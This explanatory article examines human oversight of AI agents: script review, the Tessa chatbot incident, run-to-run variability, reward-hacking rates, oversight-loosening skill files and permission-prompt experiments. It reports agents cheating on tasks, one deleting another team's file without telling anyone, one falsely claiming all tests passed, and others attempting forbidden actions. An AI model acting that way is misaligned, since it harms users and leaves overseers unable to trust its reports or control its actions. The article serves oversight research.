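# Human oversight of AI agents that generate new behaviour on each run

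## How is software supervised when its behaviour is written in advance?

Human oversight of software means approving, watching, correcting and stopping what a program does on people's behalf. For most of the history of automation, people did this mainly by reading what a program would do and approving it before it ran. If a customer-service bot has 200 prewritten replies, for example, a manager can read them all in an afternoon, strike out any that promise too much, and know every sentence a customer could receive. If the company instead tells an AI agent to "resolve the complaint", the agent may look up the order, write an apology, issue a refund or email the warehouse, in a sequence and wording that nobody has written in advance. The manager can read the instruction, but it leaves open nearly everything the agent will do.

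An agent is a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the end, so handling a hundred complaints as separate tasks takes a hundred runs. During a run, the agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a single action that it asks its software to carry out, such as refunding $40 to a card. The transcript records the run's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. A script is behaviour that people have written out in advance, such as fixed replies, a decision tree or a fixed program. In script review, a person reads and approves the script before anyone uses it.

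People can oversee software before a run, by reviewing its script, or during or after the run. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton School, illustrates the last two with the example of a hospital that lets chatbots answer patients. In one arrangement, a staff member approves each answer before it appears in the chat. This can stop a bad answer from reaching the patient, but it takes up staff time, and the hospital has to work out how many chatbots one person can handle. In another, the chatbots answer alone and managers audit finished chats from time to time. This is much cheaper, but the patient has already read the answer by the time a manager checks it.

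A reviewer or an automated check can make two kinds of error at any of these moments. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags. If 1,000 actions include 10 harmful ones, and a reviewer stops 8 of those along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones, the miss rate is 20% (2 in 10) and the false-alarm rate is 10% (99 in 990). Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by approving everything.

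### Write, read, approve, lock

Script review follows much the same steps wherever people use it. One person writes the behaviour down, another reads it, and someone with authority approves it. The organisation then locks the script, so any change must also be read and approved. The material under review depends on the kind of software.

A chatbot whose behaviour is written in advance follows a dialogue tree, a set of prewritten lines with rules that pick the next line according to what the user has typed. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how one such chatbot, Tessa, was written. Tessa delivered a programme called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The team turned an existing online course into an introduction and eight conversations, with replies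 short enough for a text message. An institutional review board, which vets research on people, approved the study's procedures and materials. Once people were using Tessa, team members read the transcripts every month, discussed awkward exchanges at a weekly meeting, agreed on new wording and tracked each change until it was made.

The readers need not all be professionals. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports that both clinicians and people who had recovered from an eating disorder took part in designing ED ESSI, a rule-based chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment.

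Robotic process automation (RPA) applies the same idea to office work. An RPA bot repeats a fixed sequence of steps, such as copying figures from one system into another or filling in forms. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *RPA Program Playbook* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, compares a bot to an Excel macro. Agencies commonly approve the underlying RPA software once and then give each bot its own smaller approval.

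A companion guide, the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), covers the steps for a single bot:

- The agency writes a process design document, which sets out what the bot will do at each step and which systems it will affect.
- A developer builds the bot in a separate environment and tests it together with a tester.
- The process owner, meaning the person who did the task before the bot, checks the results.
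- An administrator moves the bot into live use. The administrator has no access to the environment where someone could alter the code.
- Nobody makes ad hoc changes to the live bot. If the task changes, the process owner files a change request, and the RPA office decides on it.

Engineers supervise ordinary programs through code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change, often before it enters the shared code. Engineers at Google review essentially every change before it goes in. Greiler explains in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* that at least one reviewer must be an owner of that part of the code. *Modern Code Review*, a study of the practice at Google, draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Review can work at this scale because a reviewer can concentrate on the change, since earlier reviewers have approved the rest of the code and it has not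 changed since.

### What one approval buys

Script review is useful mainly because the reader can see everything that was written in advance. With a list of fixed replies, the reader sees every possible output. An RPA bot or a program may have too many outputs to list, but the reader sees every instruction and can in principle work out what the software will do with a given input. Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, in *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (2022), judged that relying on human-written lines reduces the risk of harmful content "to almost none". The federal controls guide rates RPA bots less risky than human staff from a strict compliance standpoint, since a bot can do only what somebody has programmed.

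One approval also covers all later runs, because the script does not change between them. This makes it defensible to run a scripted chatbot without a human monitoring its conversations. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a rule-based bot that was available around the clock, with a notice warning users that no human was monitoring it.

People can also trace a fault, such as a bad reply, to a line in the script and then to whoever wrote and approved that line. When Chan and colleagues found a harmful reply, they could rewrite that one line to correct every later conversation that reached it. Under the controls guide, larger RPA programmes should record who worked on which segment of each bot, for much the same purpose.

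This supervision depends on locking the software's behaviour and on someone checking that it stays locked. The GSA Office of Inspector General's audit *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found inadequate checks at the General Services Administration, the US agency that set up the community of practice behind the two RPA guides. By December 2022 the agency had 119 active bots. Its own policy required monitoring that would raise an alert if a bot read or moved more data than it should, weekly reading of activity logs by the staff who ran the bots, and a yearly review of each bot. The agency never developed the monitoring, never gave those staff access to the logs, and did not complete the yearly reviews. RPA managers and staff told the auditors that many of the policy's security requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 the agency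 published a revised policy that left out all three checks. The Office of Inspector General's page for the audit lists four of its seven recommendations as open.

The audit mainly found missing controls and leftover access rights, which tell us more about human diligence than about the reliability of bots. But the agency still did not do the reading its policy called for, even though oversight was about as easy as it can be, with fixed behaviour and little more than a hundred bots.

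### Where scripts fail

The most common problem Chan and colleagues found was user input the writers had not foreseen. Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves. One user answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and the script's next line encouraged her to "keep on recognizing your great qualities". When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, she typed "Don't eat", and Tessa praised her for her hard work.

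A reader could reasonably have approved either of those lines, because each is harmless by itself. The harm came from pairing the line with what the user had just typed, and nobody can list everything users may type. So a reader can check every line the software may output without seeing every conversation it may produce.

Keyword rules fail in a similar way. A user who was practising how to turn away from negative talk about bodies wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations". The phrase set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and then kept her in a loop until she gave up and left. The module belonged to the wider platform of X2AI, the company that hosted Tessa, so even this early version could send users messages from outside the Body Positive script.

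The team replaced most of the general praise with neutral wording. The reply to "Don't eat" now thanked the user for thinking about the question, but the team conceded that it still did not address the problem of not eating. Some fixes caused new faults. For example, after the team added a reminder message in January 2020, users found that they could not unsubscribe.

The reviewers covered 52,129 user comments and about 105,000 chatbot messages in at most 60 hours, or under a second and a half per message. They could presumably work this fast only because they already knew Tessa's lines and just had to look for places where one did not fit. In the 26,305 user comments that they read from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found several minor errors but no serious ones. However, they had no scoring guide and did not measure how many errors they missed, so they may have missed serious ones.

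A single RPA bot can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, and it will repeat a mistake in its approved instructions in every one of them. The controls guide therefore recommends adding human approval during the run for some categories of transaction, although this makes the process somewhat less efficient. Bots can also break when the RPA office isn't told about an update to a system they use.

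Scripted chatbots are also dull, which is a commercial weakness. Başar and colleagues point out that a limited set of lines makes conversations repetitive, and that users of programmes meant to last many sessions stop coming back after one. Operators therefore have a continuing reason to let their chatbots say something new.

### The Tessa case

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, had funded Tessa's development and put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. X2AI, by then renamed Cass, operated it free of charge. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the research team, later told reporters that all of Tessa's responses were pre-programmed and that "it couldn't go off the rails" (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

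Later in 2022, Cass added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, that could compose answers nobody had written in advance. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed the addition in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). He called it an "enhanced question and answer feature".

The change became publicly known in May 2023, after news reports that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and received advice to lose one to two pounds a week and run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. She posted about it, others got similar answers, and on 30 May NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) that Cass, the chatbot's operator, had determined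 that about 25 of the 25,000 messages from that holiday weekend, or one in a thousand, were unhealthy.

For several days, the people responsible for the Tessa chatbot could not say what kind of program was producing its words. In Cheddar News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said that someone had hacked the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. Fitzsimmons-Craft said in WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) that she did not know how the advice had got in. In Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*, she guessed that the cause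 was a bug or "a feature turned on".

The accounts agree more about who had reviewed what than the dispute suggests. The researchers had written and tested the Body Positive conversations. Both they and NEDA said they had not reviewed the generative feature, and Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development. Cass had its own safeguards. Rauws said that the company restricted the feature's data to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to the generated answers, and that the weight-loss advice had come with a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. These measures control the material used to generate an answer and the text around it, but they don't require anyone to read the answer itself.

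The published statements do not settle whether Cass had permission to make the change. Rauws says that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. Later writing tends to follow NEDA's account. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) says that the provider replaced the scripted set-up without NEDA's knowledge, whereas Cass maintained that it had kept to the contract and described the change as an added feature.

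Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation sent in screenshots in which Tessa steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks such as chips. Rauws says the text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. Both could be right, because the platform had its own modules from the start, but nobody has shown where the line came from. (The complaint is also hard to reconcile with NEDA's statement that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the May weekend without complaints to the organisation.) If Rauws is right, a person wrote a line that did the same kind of damage as the generated ones, and whatever review it received did not stop it.

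Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, dispute that Tessa was ever truly rule-based. They note that the original version contained a proprietary AI algorithm, and cite the "great qualities" reply as a sign of it. The example is weak support because, in the developers' account, the algorithm only sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure so that Tessa could pick a suitable prewritten reply, and the "great qualities" line was a standard response that the team fixed partly by making more use of that sorting. Such an algorithm can pick an unsuitable reply, but only from lines that people have already approved. Sharp, Torous and West argue more convincingly that nobody can assume a chatbot's test results still hold after an upgrade. Tessa's clinical trial tested the scripted version, and NEDA kept relying on it after Cass had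 changed the software.

### Why one approval no longer suffices

The Tessa case can be read as a failure of change control. Cass altered a live system, and the client, which had approved the old version, says it was not told. Under the federal RPA guide, such a change would have needed a request and an approval.

Even if Cass had filed the request and NEDA had asked its best clinician to review it, the clinician could have read a description of the feature, the list of sources and some sample answers, but not the answers users would later receive. Faults are also harder to trace because, as The Wall Street Journal noted, generated answers have no clear origin, unlike a line in a decision tree.

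Başar and colleagues had run into the same difficulty a year earlier, when they designed a health chatbot that would mix human-written and generated replies. Experts would write lines for each stage of the conversation, language models would propose alternatives, a filter would remove harmful ones, and another model would choose the reply. The designers wanted the filter because they could not know what the language models would generate. A reviewer can approve the experts' lines, the rules and the filter without having read what a given user will see.

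An agent composes actions as well as sentences, and it may take a different route each time it gets the same task. Before a run, a reviewer can examine the instruction, the list of tools and the test results. The reviewer cannot examine the actions themselves, such as issuing a refund, sending an email or deleting a file, because the agent has not yet generated them.

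## How much does an agent's behaviour differ from run to run?

An agent that gets the same complaint twice may refund the customer the first time and offer a replacement the second. This variation makes testing harder, because one good run doesn't guarantee the next. Nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because there is no script to review, though people often cite the variation as the reason. A program that rolls dice also varies from run to run, but a reader can approve every line of it. An agent with all the randomness removed would still do things that nobody had read beforehand.

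### Why the same instruction leads to different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "refund" 60%, "replacement" 30% and "photo" 10%. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so at temperature 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, here "refund".

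Small differences grow during a run. If the model happens to sample "photo", the agent emails the customer to ask for a photo, the customer's answer goes into the transcript, and the agent bases its later choices on that answer.

Temperature zero doesn't remove all variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The small difference that results can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer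 affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Operators who run their own models can therefore get repeatable answers if they accept slower responses.

The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A shop may update its returns page, or a colleague may edit a file. The agent then has different inputs, but a person who typed the same instruction both times sees only that it behaved differently.

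The model itself can change too, sometimes without the user noticing. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested four coding agents and registered the design in advance, including the model versions. Codex CLI still ran its default model instead of the registered one, because the command that started it did not name a model. Another agent used a model alias, and its records do not show which model the alias pointed to that day. In each of 62 steps, Gemini CLI logged two different model names. If this can happen even when a researcher tries to hold the model fixed, it presumably happens often in ordinary offices.

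### Would a perfectly repeatable agent be reviewable?

Suppose a company freezes the model and makes its agent fully repeatable, so that the agent always answers the same complaint with the same actions. A manager could record the agent's runs on 10,000 complaints and approve every one. Those approvals would cover only complaints that matched one of the 10,000 word for word. When a customer writes something new, the agent produces a run that the manager has never seen. Tessa's writers could not foresee what users would type either, but they had written every reply in the Body Positive programme.

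The number of possible runs is also very large. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent has three reasonable options at each, there are 3^20 paths, or about 3.5 billion. A person who spent one minute reading each path would need about 6,600 years to read them all. Doubling the task to 40 steps squares the number of paths.

The number of possible paths explains only part of the difficulty. An ordinary program with 20 three-way branches also has 3.5 billion paths, but engineers routinely approve such programs because they can read the 20 rules that choose between the branches. An agent's choices come instead from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can reliably work out from those numbers what it will do with a new complaint. The difficulty therefore comes from open-ended inputs combined with a decision process that people cannot read, and has little to do with randomness.

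Repeatability helps after something has gone wrong, because an engineer who can replay a run exactly can change one input at a time until the fault disappears.

### Counting successes over several runs

Since one run says little about the next, testers run the same task several times. They summarise the results with two measures that have confusingly similar names:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
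- pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is 99.999999% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k, which OpenAI researchers popularised in 2021 for models that write code, suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works. If a company has eight customers with the same problem, pass^k is the more useful measure, because each customer gets only one run.

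Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced the measure pass^k in June 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded on under half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Current models are far more capable, so those scores are out of date. But even an agent that succeeds on 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs in a row without a failure.

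The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If an agent instead always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. An average success rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, and a buyer needs results from repeated runs of each task to know where an agent falls in that range.

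Both measures depend only on whether the task succeeded. An agent may take a different route in each of eight successful runs, and in one of them it may have deleted someone's files.

### Misconduct is a frequency too

A failure rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something it should not. The security startup Gray Swan publishes such rates for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy whatever measures success. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without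 reporting this.

In the results from late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He calls these figures shares of scenarios, but Gray Swan defines them as shares of runs, and 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be only a fifth of one scenario.

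The estimated cheating rates are quite uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps between models ranked next to each other mean little, although the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Even the lowest rate adds up over many runs. If real work led GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat as often as the test scenarios do, which is doubtful, a company with 1,000 runs a day should expect about eight cheats a day. The chance of no cheating in 100 independent runs would be about 45%.

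An average cheating rate also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of about 4% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. A tester would catch the first agent as soon as they tried that scenario, but might need dozens of runs to catch the second. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports a real case of concentrated cheating. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks, but on one task from another suite it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second suite, which made it easier to get around.

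Low rates are also recent and depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI counted any shortcut that was outside the task's scope or banned by the rules, so its figures are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

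Small changes to the situation can greatly affect how often agents cheat. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a set of tests on models from 2024 and 2025, found them quite sensitive to simple changes in prompt wording. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents cheated more often after seeing a teammate cheat and get the work accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

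A failure rate therefore describes an agent in a particular setting, and a company that moves the agent to a new setting can't assume the rate will stay the same. Deciding how many runs are needed to estimate a rate is a separate statistical problem.

### What people can still read before a run

People can still review the agent's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the tests it must pass.

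Agents often receive more instructions than the person who starts the run realises, because they also load instruction files that other people wrote. A skill is a reusable package of such instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to proceed without asking, and lines that increase it, such as an instruction to wait for approval before deploying.

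About 5.8% of the skills contained at least one line that loosens oversight, and 16.9% contained at least one that tightens it. The 5.8% is probably an underestimate, because the classifier found only 61% of the loosening lines in a hand-labelled test set. About 70% of loosening lines applied in all circumstances, rather than only in specific ones such as automated tests. The most common type was an instruction to use a setting that suppresses permission prompts. Most loosening lines were written to let work continue without interruptions, not as attacks.

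Lines that loosen oversight were more common in skills where they could do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of text about oversight, those that install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a line that loosens oversight, and they were less likely to contain one that tightens it.

Automated scanners are not yet a good substitute for reading these files. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of the lines that loosen oversight, and just over a quarter of its flags were right. The scanners were built to look for malicious content, which probably explains much of their poor results. When the researchers gave the language model behind the scanners their own definitions of loosening and tightening, it caught 61% of the loosening lines, and 71% of its flags were right. The task is hard partly because a line's meaning depends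 on where it appears. For example, "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never".

Human review looks more practical here than the number of files suggests. People copy skills far more often than they rewrite them, so 960 distinct lines, about 1% of the total, account for half of all the loosening lines. A few people could read those in a day or two, and could ask whoever wrote the most copied skills to change them.

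A reviewer can't tell from reading an instruction whether an agent will follow it. Dhuri tested this by placing a 278-word rules file where four coding agents would read it, then scoring their work on small programs with hidden tests. The file changed three agents' scores by less than 2.5 percentage points, but Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

The cause was a conflict between two rules, which Dhuri had not noticed when writing the file. One rule called for idempotency keys, which are labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and so avoid, for example, charging a card twice. The other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not specify such keys. Three agents left the keys out, while Codex CLI added them. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex CLI then reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself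 did pass, but it was failing more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri missed the conflict in a file shorter than a page, so a manager who approves forty pages of instructions is unlikely to notice every conflict in them.

Dhuri also set up forbidden actions, such as sending a request to a service marked as off limits, and put a software gate in front of the service to block them. Agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate stopped all five. Five attempts are far too few to tell whether the file made any difference. All five came from one agent, and each combination of agent, task and file ran only once, so the study doesn't measure how consistently an agent obeys. It does show how an enforced rule differs from a written one, because the gate worked whether or not the agent had taken any notice of the file.

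For this reason, permissions are easier to review than instructions, provided that software enforces them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose that developers write a "behavioral envelope" for each application, a specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and points at which a human must approve, and limits what each part may do. Other software enforces those limits during the run. A reviewer can read and approve this specification much as an agency approves the design document for an RPA bot, but it sets only the outer limits. If it allows refunds of up to $50, the reviewer knows that no customer will get $500, but not which customers will get $50 or what the agent will write to them. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype demonstrates some of the mechanisms, but it isn't evidence of how well an envelope would contain a capable agent in daily use.

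### Experts who write the test

Test scenarios are what is left to review, and some developers want to concentrate human expertise there. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, calls the expert's role "Human-on-the-Bridge". Before testing starts, the expert describes the setting and chooses what to measure and how to score it, rather than reading every response. The expert can also add traps, which are situations designed to bring out a particular failure, such as a patient who needs emergency care but asks a medical agent for reassurance.

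One language model plans the test and another plays the user, adapting each message to what the agent has said. Several more models, called "jurors", then read the whole transcript and score it from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety and resistance to manipulation. By default, one juror is strict, one is lenient and one looks for hidden weaknesses. If their scores are too far apart, they can see each other's reasons and score again. The final score is the median, and the system computes a confidence figure from the spread, so scores of 8, 7 and 3 give a result of 7 with a confidence of 0.5. People can then review the disputed or severe cases.

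Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the tool, argues that manual review is too slow, costly and inconsistent to repeat for every new version of an agent. This seems right, given how often models and instructions change. Testers can also rerun an expert's scenario on later models.

However, the confidence figure only measures whether the jurors agree, and jurors that run on the same language model may share its blind spots and agree on a wrong answer. The test also varies from run to run, because the simulated user writes new messages each time. Two versions of an agent may get different scores just because one had an easier conversation, so testers need to repeat the whole evaluation before drawing strong conclusions from a small change in score.

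Like Tessa's developers, the expert can't anticipate every situation. The developers tested the ones they had thought of, which did not include a user typing "Don't eat". A trap library can grow with each incident and will probably cover far more than one team could imagine alone, but an agent will still meet some situations that nobody put in the test.

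## Can a person approve each action as it comes?

Tests can't cover every situation, but a person can review each action before the agent takes it. A permission prompt is a request to allow or refuse a single tool call. It restores the main benefit of script review one action at a time, because a person reads the exact action and the agent can't proceed without approval.

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Much of it concerns Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product's original default required users to approve every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system), so they couldn't start a long task and walk away.

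### From tool call to approval

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install some downloaded software, and the agent decides to run the command "python3 setup.py". With prompts switched on, the steps are roughly these:

1. The agent puts the command into a tool call, and the software around the model holds it back.
2. The software compares the call with a list of rules. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a prompt. So does anything covered by an allow-rule, which is a user's standing permission for a type of command.
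3. If no rule applies, the software shows the command to the developer, who can allow it once, allow it and turn off future prompts of that kind, or refuse it.
4. The software runs an approved command and adds the result to the transcript. After a refusal, the agent has to find another way or stop.

A developer asked to approve a command that runs setup.py can read the whole command and still not know what it will do, because the instructions are inside the file. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user to judge the action. The reports only cover cases where files were damaged, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

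Reading the finished code doesn't replace the approval prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. A developer could approve a flawless program without learning that the agent had uploaded a password while writing it.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

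That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve 99.5%, while someone who accepted every prompt unread would approve 100%. Real users approve 97%, so they refuse more often than the perfect reviewer would. They presumably turn down some harmless commands because they want the work done differently, and we can't tell from the 97% whether the five dangerous prompts are among the 30 they refuse.

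The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a developer may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, while few people care how an agent lists the contents of a folder. The 39% does show that people read plans and that their answers change what happens next.

Allow-rules are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. This can be reasonable on an isolated test machine, but elsewhere it removes the prompts for dangerous actions along with the tedious ones.

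Developers differ in how carefully they say they check permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate.

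However, 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do this in practice, clicking quickly through everything else is a sensible use of their time, and a 97% approval rate is nothing to worry about. To find out, someone has to show people a request to approve a dangerous action and see what they do.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

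Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

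The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that judges each tool call, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction:

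| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Human approval added almost nothing to the check. The check alone stopped 937 commands, and the two together would have stopped 943. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot.

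The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they are more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and a tester who assumed that the study's computer was disposable had little reason to protect it. The testers' level of skill is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart caption. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, or made them hurry if they thought the study measured speed.

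Anthropic also makes the agent and the check, and it published the result to explain why it was making the check the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones the check was designed to block, the 89% overstates how well the check works. The decline within sessions may also have occurred because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. The article doesn't say whether Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random.

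These doubts are more about how much better the check is than whether it is better. Even if developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41%, less than half the check's rate. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check beats constant approvals, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. The experiment also measured only misses, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the same sessions.

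Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also leaves out sessions that were never flagged, so if the safety systems flag more trivial incidents in one mode, that mode will have a lower percentage even if it is no safer.

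The automated check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It conceded in its earlier post that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request. The experiment suggests that few people still do so after 50 prompts.

### When the prompt is easier to judge

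People did much better in a smaller experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 11 actions that the day's goals required and 7 that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each action's description gave the recipient, the data or the amount of money in ordinary language.

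The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and refused about 6% of the required actions. Nearly all of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach but which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action.

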